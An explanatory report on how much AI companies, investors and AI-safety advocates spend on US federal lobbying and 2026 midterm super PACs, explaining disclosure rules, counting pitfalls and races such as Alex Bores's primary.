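# AI industry lobbying and AI safety advocacy: how much each side spends in US politics

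## How political money is disclosed, and who the two sides are

Artificial intelligence companies, their investors and groups that want stricter rules for AI all spend money to influence US law. Some of the money pays lobbyists, who try to persuade members of Congress and federal officials directly. Some buys advertising for or against candidates, most recently in the November 2026 midterms. Nonprofits also spend money on research and public education. People often claim that industry far outspends safety advocacy, which is work to win stronger legal safeguards against harm from advanced AI. Checking this claim requires adding up filings under several laws, which differ on what a filer must count and whom it must name.

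### Lobbying reports

Lobbying figures come from reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a 1995 law that Congress amended in 2007. The Act requires employers of paid federal lobbyists to register with the Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate and to report every quarter. The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over any three-month period. A contact can be a call, a meeting or an email, but it must be with a covered official: a member of Congress, a congressional aide, the president, White House staff or a senior political appointee. Research and preparation for these contacts count towards the 20 percent.

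A lobbying firm does not have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. These thresholds took effect in January 2025, and the next adjustment is due on January 1, 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* page. A small advocacy group whose director occasionally visits Congress may therefore not appear in the filings. Once an organisation has registered, it must keep filing until it formally ends its registration, even for quarters in which it did no lobbying.

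Each lobbying report gives one dollar figure. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, while an organisation with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses. The figure is a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earns $5,700 reports $10,000. If the figure is below $5,000, the filer ticks a box instead of giving an amount. An organisation's total covers staff time and overhead, including the cost of a chief executive's trip to Washington, even if the executive does not meet the definition of a lobbyist.

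An organisation's reported lobbying total also includes the fees it pays to outside lobbying firms, so adding the firms' reports to it counts those fees twice. If a company reports $500,000 and its outside firm reports $80,000 from that company, the company spent $500,000, because that figure already includes the $80,000. Trade association dues can also be counted twice, because a member company must include the share of its dues that the association uses for lobbying, while the association reports its own lobbying in full.

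Two companies that lobby Congress equally hard can also report different totals, because filers may use either the Act's definitions of lobbying or, if they qualify, the definitions they already use for tax. The tax definitions include lobbying of state and local officials and appeals to the public, and the Clerk of the House does not let filers who choose them subtract those costs. Under the Act's definitions, a company leaves out the cost of airtime for advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives.

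The larger difficulty for anyone studying AI is that filers do not break the money down by subject. They complete a separate page for each general issue area, using one of 79 codes listed by the Clerk of the House. AI has no code, and the nearest are "Computer Industry" and "Science/Technology". AI appears only if the filer mentions it on a free-text line for specific issues. The Clerk's *Page Two* instructions ask filers to be specific on that line and to give more than a bill number. The page also lists the houses of Congress and agencies contacted, the names of the lobbyists and any foreign interest, but it has no line for dollar amounts.

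The filings therefore don't show how much an organisation spent on AI lobbying. Suppose a hospital chain reports $400,000 for a quarter in which its lobbyists worked almost entirely on Medicare payments, and one sentence of the report mentions AI diagnostic tools. The chain counts as an AI lobbying client, the usual term for an organisation whose reports mention AI at least once in the period. A tally of what such clients spend includes the whole $400,000.

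Counts of organisations, by contrast, tend to be too low. For *Generative Influence* (2026), Mike Tanglis and Eileen O'Grady of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, searched the free text of lobbying reports for AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They warn that any such search undercounts, because a company that writes "energy infrastructure" may well have been lobbying about data centres. They also point to influence that lobbying reports don't include, such as the work of data-centre companies and their consultants in the federal energy regulator's stakeholder process.

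### Election money and nonprofits

Election spending falls under different laws and a different agency, the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The main vehicle for it in the AI contest is the super PAC, a type of political committee that arose from two court rulings in 2010. As the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC* explains, a super PAC may take unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. It can instead make independent expenditures, which the FEC's *Other filers* page defines as spending on communications that expressly call for the election or defeat of a named candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate or party.

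A super PAC must disclose its donors to the FEC. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that this does not always reveal the original source of the money, because the listed donor can be another organisation. That organisation is often a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code.

A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group may lobby without limit, and the IRS, the federal tax agency, allows lobbying to be its only activity. It may also work in election campaigns, as long as this is not its primary activity. The group reports its large donors to the IRS, but the public generally does not learn their names (Chung 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). Election law makes an exception when a nonprofit itself spends more than $250 on independent expenditures in an election. It must then file with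 the FEC and, under FEC guidance, name people who contributed more than $200 during the year. If it gives the money to a super PAC instead, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit's name.

Charities, or 501(c)(3)s, face much tighter limits. They may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of their activities. Most charities are held to that vague standard, but Chung describes a numerical alternative that public charities can choose. It lets a charity spend 20 percent of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying without owing a special tax, plus 15 percent of the second $500,000, 10 percent of the third and 5 percent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity with a budget of $2 million could spend $250,000 on lobbying, and one with a budget of $17 million would reach the $1 million limit. Nonpartisan research generally does not count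 as lobbying, and neither does contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. A charity's whole budget is therefore a poor measure of its lobbying, though the research it pays for may still shape a bill.

Some spending falls outside both disclosure systems. If a 501(c)(4) runs an ad that praises or attacks an AI bill and mentions no candidate, the cost is not an independent expenditure, and the airtime is not a lobbying expense under the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own definitions. The public may learn of such a campaign only from the group or its donors.

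### One gift, several numbers

The most important organisations in AI politics are networks, each made up of a super PAC, its affiliated committees (often one for each party) and a nonprofit. Money moves among these groups, and because affiliated committees may not share a bank account, each transfer produces its own entries. The following example is invented.

| What happens | Type of figure | Amount | Public trace |
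|---|---|---|---|
| An investor promises to support a network | Pledge | $10 million | A press release |
| The investor pays the network's nonprofit | Receipt | $6 million | None that names the investor |
| The nonprofit pays the main super PAC | Transfer, and a second receipt | $4 million | FEC report naming the nonprofit |
| The main super PAC pays an affiliated super PAC | Transfer, and a third receipt | $3 million | FEC reports of both committees |
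| The affiliate buys advertisements against a candidate | Expenditure | $2.5 million | FEC report naming the candidate |

The investor has given $6 million. Adding the three receipts gives $13 million raised, and adding every outgoing payment gives $9.5 million spent, although only $2.5 million bought advertising. A reporter writing on the day of the pledge would give the figure as $10 million. Nobody has filed anything false. An accurate count of money raised includes only what enters the network from outside, and an accurate count of money spent includes only what leaves it. Neither includes a pledge until the donor pays.

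### What the two networks want

The main policy dispute between the two largest AI networks is over preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state AI laws. Congress has passed no broad AI statute, while state legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025. That year Congress considered blocking state rules through the Republican tax and spending law, and preemption became a dominant subject of AI lobbying, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). In December President Trump signed an executive order that tries to stop states from regulating AI.

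Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in 2025, wants light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. Its main funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* quotes the network's mission, which includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI. The argument for this position is that developers cannot sensibly build one product to meet fifty sets of rules, and that the resulting delay would benefit Chinese competitors.

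Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, opposes federal efforts to freeze state lawmaking "without adequate federal safeguards". Because Congress has stalled, its supporters see state laws as the only binding rules available, and a federal override that didn't replace those laws would leave no binding rules.

The two networks' positions are closer than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both accept some guardrails and agree on the need to protect children online. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, preemption of state laws would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Josh Vlasto, a co-leader of Leading the Future, denied that the group opposes state laws as such.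 The networks disagree about how much a federal law must contain before it displaces state laws, and whether states may set stricter rules than the federal ones.

New York's RAISE Act gives a better idea of how far apart the two sides are than either man's description. The act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Before it became law, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought it closer to a California law. Leading the Future supports the final version, but it campaigned against Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who had pushed for the stronger version, when he ran for Congress. Public First backed him. This suggests that Leading the Future accepts modest state disclosure requirements but will spend money to defeat a politician who wants much stronger ones.

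### Other advocates, and Anthropic

Many groups outside both networks want AI rules for reasons that have little to do with catastrophic risk. Tanglis and O'Grady note that AI's critics include scientists who warn of human extinction, but their own list of harms covers chatbots implicated in suicides, biased decisions, lost jobs and strain on the power grid. Public Citizen asks Congress to reject blanket preemption, write enforceable rules for each sector, and refuse to let taxpayers underwrite speculative AI finance. Unions also lobby on AI, to defend jobs and working conditions. One lobbying report in ProPublica's database, by contrast, lists its subject as "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". Groups with these different aims can end up on the same side of a preemption vote. But a hospital workers' union that lobbies about automated scheduling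 is not spending on catastrophic risk, so a total for every non-corporate group that mentions AI will overstate the money available for that cause.

Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, both lobbies for itself and funds safety advocacy. It disclosed its gift to Public First Action, which does not name its donors. A spokesman told CNBC that the money may go only toward educating the public about AI policy.

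## Federal lobbying on AI: organisations, lobbyists and dollars

Most published figures on AI lobbying come from three organisations. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, counts the organisations that lobby on AI. Public Citizen counts both the organisations and their lobbyists, and Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, adds up the fees. All three start by searching lobbying reports for words connected with AI, so their figures depend heavily on which words they choose.

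### Organisations and lobbyists

OpenSecrets counts organisations that lobby on AI by searching lobbying reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*. It found about 460 in 2023, up more than 190 percent from the year before, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. That implies about 158 organisations in 2022, the number Henshall (2024) gives in TIME. OpenSecrets' count rose to 648 in 2024 and 774 in 2025, when more than 3,500 reports mentioned AI. Articles give slightly different totals for 2023 (451, 458 and 460), probably because some filers submit late or amended reports.

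Some of the figures cover only part of a year. ABC News reported 462 organisations for 2024 before the year was over. The Financial Times counted more than 500 in July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. Comparing that count with the full-year figure of 648 for 2024 would wrongly suggest that the number fell.

*AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (Tech Edition, 2025) wrongly reports a 141 percent increase in lobbying spending. The figure is based on OpenSecrets' count of organisations lobbying on AI, which rose from 458 in 2023 to 648 in 2024. The 2024 count is 141 percent of the 2023 count, so the increase is 41 percent. The count also does not measure how much the organisations spent.

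Public Citizen's search is broader, since it also covers data centres, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms such as "facial recognition". Tanglis and O'Grady counted clients, individual lobbyists, and lobbyist–client pairs. A lobbyist with five AI clients counts as five pairs.

| Year | Clients | Lobbyists | Share of all federal lobbyists | Lobbyist–client pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 315 | 1,311 | 11% | 1,669 |
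| 2021 | 283 | 1,269 | 10% | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 304 | 1,332 | 11% | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 594 | 2,210 | 17% | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 821 | 3,101 | 24% | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 26% | 6,110 |

All three measures were flat until 2022 and rose steeply in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer lobbyist-client pairs as a measure of activity, because the number of lobbyists stays the same when one of them takes on the extra work of five more AI clients. Pairs grew by 265 percent between 2022 and 2025, against 168 percent for lobbyists. Most of the growth in pairs came from new clients. The number of clients more than tripled, while the average number of lobbyists per client rose only from 5.5 to 6.0.

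Public Citizen found nearly twice as many clients as OpenSecrets in 2022 (304 against about 158) and about a third more in 2025 (1,024 against 774). Its broader search terms probably explain much of the 2022 gap, since companies were lobbying on self-driving cars before most of them used the term AI in their reports. They are unlikely to explain all of the 2025 gap, because by then 90 percent of the lobbyists Public Citizen counted had matched on AI itself. The choice of terms also affects the measured growth rate. OpenSecrets started from a lower base, so its figures show the number of organisations almost quintupling in three years. They show growth of more than 190 percent in 2023 alone, compared with 95 percent in Public Citizen's figures.

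### What "corporate" covers

Public Citizen's most quoted comparison is between corporate and non-corporate clients. In 2025, corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 lobbyist-client pairs, or 82 percent, and all other clients for 1,094. Tanglis and O'Grady call these pairs "lobbyists", but there were only 3,570 AI lobbyists in total, and those with several clients are counted once for each. The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists were all companies or corporate trade groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce led with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which makes tax software, with 51.

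The ratio of more than four to one compares corporate with non-corporate lobbying, not the AI industry with its critics. Software and services companies made up only about 29 percent of the corporate pairs. The industry classification that Public Citizen used excludes Meta and Google from that group, but most of the remaining corporate clients are not technology companies in the usual sense. They include Walmart, the American Hospital Association, the drug makers' trade group PhRMA, and 57 clients in the defence industry. The non-corporate clients include universities and unions as well as advocacy groups.

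Some corporate clients also lobby against AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, which represents record labels, wants to stop AI companies from training models on its members' music without permission. It paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, close to what Nvidia paid, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside lobbyists more than Apple or Anthropic did.

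This makes it hard to accept the strongest version of the claim that industry outspends its critics. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, and the music industry spends money in support of stricter copyright rules.

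### How much money

Bloomberg Government puts AI lobbying at almost $130 million for 2025, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, which it calls a record. Its analysts searched lobbying reports for more than thirty terms, including loose ones such as "big data", "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". They then added up the income that outside lobbying firms declared on the matching reports, leaving out the reports that organisations file for their own in-house lobbyists.

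This method can overstate or understate spending on AI lobbying. It counts a client's whole fee even when the lobbying firm's report covers taxes and trade as well as AI. It also counts nothing for a company that does all its AI lobbying with its own staff, which is a large omission because the biggest technology companies employ their own lobbyists.

Bloomberg Government puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at about $5.3 billion. The AI fees equal about 2.5 percent of that, yet AI lobbyists were 26 percent of all federal lobbyists. The percentages differ so much partly because Bloomberg Government leaves out in-house work and Public Citizen counts a lobbyist in full for a single mention of AI in a year. Neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of federal lobbying that concerns AI.

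Bloomberg Government's figure for the first quarter of 2026 is more than $53 million, 36 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026). That growth rate implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the "record" $37.2 million of the fourth quarter of 2025. Bloomberg Government probably changed its search terms or revised its data between the two analyses, so the rise from $37.2 million to $53 million is not a reliable measure of growth over the winter.

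Other publications report what each company spent on lobbying of every kind. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) gives 2025 totals of $26.29 million for Meta, $9.36 million for Microsoft and $4.9 million for Nvidia. Issue One's *Reeling from major lawsuit losses, Big Tech injects huge sums* (2026) reports a combined $20 million for eleven technology companies in the first quarter of 2026. These totals are accurate, but they are misleading as measures of AI lobbying because much of the money goes to other subjects. Changes in a company's spending can also have little to do with AI policy. For example, ByteDance, one of Issue One's eleven companies, cut its lobbying sharply that quarter, after two years of pressure to sell TikTok or close it in the United States.

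In the same quarter, Microsoft spent nearly $2.4 million on all its federal lobbying and paid outside firms about $772,000 for work that Oprysko describes as covering a range of AI issues. Counting the whole budget as AI lobbying gives a figure three times as high as counting only the outside fees. The true amount may be above $772,000, since Microsoft's own staff also lobby on AI, or below it, since the outside firms' reports may cover other subjects too. According to Henshall, the largest technology companies were each spending more than $10 million a year on lobbying in 2024, but the share that went to AI was also unknown.

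Anthropic's total lobbying spending is the better measure of its AI lobbying. The company spent $1.6 million that quarter, including $490,000 on outside firms. Because AI is its only business, almost all of that total probably concerned AI in some way, but Bloomberg Government's method leaves out more than two-thirds of it. The same applies to OpenAI, which spent $1 million, including $330,000 on outside firms.

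### The companies, quarter by quarter

The table below gives total lobbying budgets.

| Company | All of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | joint figure only |
| OpenAI | — | $1 million | $1.2 million | joint figure only |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | — | $1.25 million | joint figure only |
| Meta | $26.29 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |

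The first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Meta's second-quarter total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives the other three second-quarter totals and Anthropic's total for 2025. Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

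Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest. In the first quarter of 2025 it spent $360,000, less than OpenAI's $560,000. A year later its quarterly spending had more than quadrupled, and in the first half of 2026 it spent more than in all of 2025. Some of this growth has to do with Anthropic's fight with the Trump administration. Oprysko reports that the administration moved to designate the company a national security threat, and that Anthropic hired three more outside firms in early 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. Anthropic would need lobbyists for that fight whatever it thought about AI safety, so its total spending is a poor measure of how much it spends pushing for stronger AI rules.

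Meta still spends far more than any of the others, but it also lobbies on far more subjects. According to Axios, its second-quarter lobbying covered online child safety, privacy and energy infrastructure as well as AI transparency. OpenAI's reports for the same quarter covered copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, which are easier to connect to its AI products.

POGO reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own totals for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added the outside firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count the same fees twice, though there may be another reason for its higher total. If it overstated both quarters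 by the same proportion, the 23 percent growth rate still holds and the three companies spent about $5.4 million in the third quarter, slightly less than Meta alone.

### What the searches miss and what they exaggerate

A keyword search of lobbying filings can miss AI lobbying that filers describe in other words. Nvidia has a large stake in export rules for AI chips, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) notes that some lobbying for the company appears in the filings only as semiconductor trade. A search for "artificial intelligence" would miss it. Bloomberg Government's list of search terms includes "GPU", a type of chip, but that term would also miss a report that mentions only semiconductors.

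Lobbying filings leave out some paid work. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners advises TurbineOne, a defence AI company, on its message. Bloomberg Government notes that the firm's fees do not appear in any report because it has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne. Written comments that a company submits to an agency in a public rulemaking also do not count as lobbying contacts under the federal Act, although they can be dozens of pages long and take lawyers weeks to prepare.

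State lobbying is probably the largest gap in a federal count. Companies, unions and advocacy groups spent $545 million lobbying California's government in 2024, and technology was among the biggest spenders after energy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). Most of that money had nothing to do with AI. But the states have written the existing AI laws, so a federal count leaves out the governments where lobbyists had AI legislation to change.

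The searches also pick up many organisations with only a slight interest in AI policy. "Every client has AI embedded now," the lobbyist Keenan Austin Reed told Bloomberg Government. The drone maker Lucid Bots paid a lobbying firm $30,000 in the first quarter of 2026, and it counts the same as Microsoft in a tally of organisations. Other companies want government business, such as Coretsu, a startup that sells AI tools to government. It paid five firms a total of $610,000 that quarter, more than any client except Microsoft. Oprysko found that some of the newcomers were hiring lobbyists to reach procurement officials, and that others only wanted to know what was coming. This spending raises the total for AI lobbying but does not put pressure on Congress for or against regulation.

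### Has lobbying blocked federal regulation?

Tanglis and O'Grady also write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress has passed no broad AI law while corporate lobbying has multiplied, but it is harder to establish that the lobbying is the reason. Lobbying reports cannot settle this because they do not record which side of a bill the lobbyist took.

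The number of lobbyists does not by itself decide what Congress passes. In 2025 the AI industry failed twice to get Congress to override state AI laws. The Senate voted almost unanimously to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from the tax bill, and in December congressional leaders gave up an attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

Still, these defeats do not refute Public Citizen. An industry could be too weak to win preemption but strong enough to stop a licensing bill, because passing a law takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, while a single committee chair or a few reluctant senators can block one. Some evidence suggests that companies use their access this way. Henshall reports that many sounded cooperative about regulation in public but argued in closed meetings for permissive or voluntary rules.

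Timing is a bigger problem for the claim, because AI lobbying was flat from 2020 to 2022 and Congress passed no broad AI regulation in those years either. The later surge cannot explain that earlier inaction. Political attention also probably drives lobbying at least as much as lobbying drives policy. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, according to an American Action Forum tally cited by POGO. About half of them aim to reduce harms, and every bill gives companies a reason to hire lobbyists. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whose firm represents Amazon, told Oprysko that the growth in lobbying "tracks with what's happening on the policy side". He has also explained inaction without reference to lobbying, saying that in a midterm year neither party wants to pass a large bill that the other could present as a victory.

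The evidence of industry influence is better on narrower questions, especially those the White House decides. According to Bloomberg Government, technology executives and lobbyists successfully pressed for more AI chip exports at a White House meeting in December 2025. Congress dropped limits on chip exports from the defence bill, and the administration revoked Biden-era safety requirements and approved sales of advanced chips to China. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stricter rules on political money, argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's inauguration and related causes produced clear "returns" in policy. The order of events fits that account, but it is also consistent with companies giving to an administration that already agreed with them, and the report does not separate the two explanations.

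Companies on the other side of the copyright dispute also say lobbying works for them. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told Bloomberg Government that the administration's position on his members' issues had improved greatly between May and December 2025. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation, and lobbyists said they would focus next on the members of Congress who would have to write it into law, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026).

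## Election spending: Leading the Future and Public First

Unlike lobbying reports, election filings show which side a group took, because a super PAC must name each candidate it spends money on and state whether it supported or opposed them. The totals that AI groups announced to the press were much higher than the amounts they reported to the FEC.

### Money announced and money received

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, according to a WIRED report cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Fairshake builds a very large fund, spends it against candidates who want regulation the industry opposes, and supports allies in both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The two networks share a strategist, according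 to the *Leading the Future* page of writer Molly White's spending tracker (Citation Needed).

Leading the Future later put its total at $125 million, and in April 2026 at more than $140 million. Its filings show little more than half of the April figure. The table lists every contribution to the main super PAC in its FEC report for 2025 and in Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers the first quarter of that year.

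| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg Brockman | $12.5 million |
| September 12, 2025 | Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million |
| February 11, 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million |
| Total | | $75.1 million |

The filings attribute half of each Andreessen Horowitz payment to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Some articles therefore report $50 million from the firm, while others report the same money as $25 million from each man.

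A few donors gave directly to the network's other committees, including the investor Ronald Conway, who gave $500,000. Citation Needed's tracker puts the whole network's receipts at $80.8 million, but the donors it lists gave only about $75.9 million. The total probably includes one transfer from Leading the Future to an affiliate as new money, since the difference of about $5 million matches the size of those transfers.

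The announced $140 million is about $64 million more than the amount in the filings. The announcement covered Leading the Future and its affiliated groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One of those groups is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue campaigns and organises supporters against stricter AI rules. It does not have to publish its donors, so it may already have received some of the $64 million.

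Another part of the $140 million probably never arrived. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give a total of $50 million, and in February it told *The New York Times* that it expected the second half by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money did not come. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff in a Slack message that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and that the super PAC had become a distraction for the company. The *Times* published the message on September 30. If the $140 million included this promise, about $39 million remains unexplained, and public records don't show how it is split between the nonprofit, state committees and other pledges.

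News stories often repeated the announced figures. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) said that Leading the Future had raised over $100 million, but the super PAC's own reports showed about $75 million. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. That total includes gifts from both Anthropic and the Brockmans, so it combines money from both sides of the dispute over regulation.

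By late October, Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) described the Leading the Future network as in decline. A Public First spokesman told The Intercept that its rival's "biggest backers are walking away", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's article. The filings support only a narrower claim, that the Brockmans stopped after one round of gifts. Andreessen Horowitz had doubled its contribution in February, and the network still had tens of millions of dollars to spend.

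### Where Leading the Future's money went

Leading the Future mostly passes its money to affiliates, which buy the advertising. Think Big supports some Democrats and opposes others, American Mission supports Republicans, and Building the Future, which began advertising in mid-October, supports candidates who favour data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, the main super PAC bought no campaign advertising itself but sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission and $3 million to a Florida state committee. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports that the network also funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor of Florida. The federal totals below exclude money for state races.

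| Committee | Independent expenditures |
|---|---|
| Think Big | $18.7 million |
| American Mission | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | $2.5 million |
| Whole network, after rounding | $37.6 million |

Citation Needed reports that the network spent this money on 50 races. Half went to supporting Republicans, 28 percent to supporting Democrats, and 22 percent, or $8.2 million, to opposing Democrats. The network spent the same amount against Alex Bores in New York, making him effectively the only candidate it tried to defeat.

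Leading the Future's ads rarely argued for AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an American Mission ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China", but did not explicitly mention AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found contradictory messages. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". Votes won by these ads are therefore not evidence of support for light regulation of AI.

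The filings show how much each committee spent and on which candidate, but they are less clear about who made the ads. Sledge found that American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million since December to a Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and that Think Big had paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. According to Bot Mutiny, the payments covered advertising production, airtime and consulting. In May the Campaign Legal Center alleged in a complaint to the FEC that the arrangement hides the consultants, pollsters and advertisers who did the work. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC cannot act on the complaint because it lacks a quorum of commissioners.

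### Public First and the smaller groups

Public First also has an arm for each party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's much larger gifts went to the related nonprofit and do not count as election money.

Sledge calculates that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million over the whole cycle, including about $10 million on the general election, which leaves nearly $28 million for primaries. Public First therefore probably spent about $23 million on primaries, much closer to Leading the Future's primary spending than one would expect from the two networks' announced resources.

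Meta's own political committees had spent $1.6 million by March 6, 2026, compared with $11.3 million for Leading the Future and $3 million for Public First, according to *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*, a tracker that combines federal and state filings. Innovation Council Action, a newer group that favours deregulation, has pledged around $100 million. The Next Web (2026) reports that its donors include the Winklevoss twins, who made their money in cryptocurrency. The pledge is larger than the receipts in Leading the Future's filings, but it doesn't show how much Innovation Council Action has spent.

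### New York's 12th District

The two networks spent more on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, than on any other race. Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, finished second in June to Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent of the vote. Published spending totals for the race range from $21.3 million to $27 million.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
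| Sledge | about $13.1 million (implied) | about $8.2 million | $21.3 million |
| Stan | about $15 million | more than $8.1 million | about $23 million (implied) |
| Fortune | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

The sources agree on the spending against Bores but differ on the spending for him, mainly because Fortune (2026) counts every super PAC that favours AI safety, while Sledge and Stan count only Public First's network. The other safety groups account for roughly $4 million to $6 million. The difference of about $2 million between Sledge and Stan probably depends on which filings and affiliated committees each included. In all three counts, Bores's supporters spent more than his opponents, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

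Fortune also describes the $27 million as spending by two AI companies, which is misleading. People closely connected to each company paid for some of the campaign, but the companies did not buy the ads. OpenAI is not among Leading the Future's listed donors, and it wrote in June that no outside political group speaks for it. Brockman has said he gave in a personal capacity. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts for elections.

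The one candidate Leading the Future set out to defeat lost, but the winner, Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an opponent of regulation in Congress. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

The result is also weak evidence of whether the advertising changed votes. Bores might have lost by more without his supporters' roughly $15 million, or he might have won if Leading the Future had stayed out. White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates who were considering a position on AI regulation.

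### The November results

AI super PACs in both camps spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to White's tracker. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a consistent total of $250 million for crypto and AI together, including $170 million for crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million, a little less than half of the AI total. Public First spent the next largest amount, about $24 million by late October, and most of the rest came from super PACs outside the two networks.

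Sledge found that competitive races in November had received only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending when he published his analysis on October 29. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported in July that Leading the Future held $31 million, and Stan reports that it still had just over $20 million at the end of the cycle.

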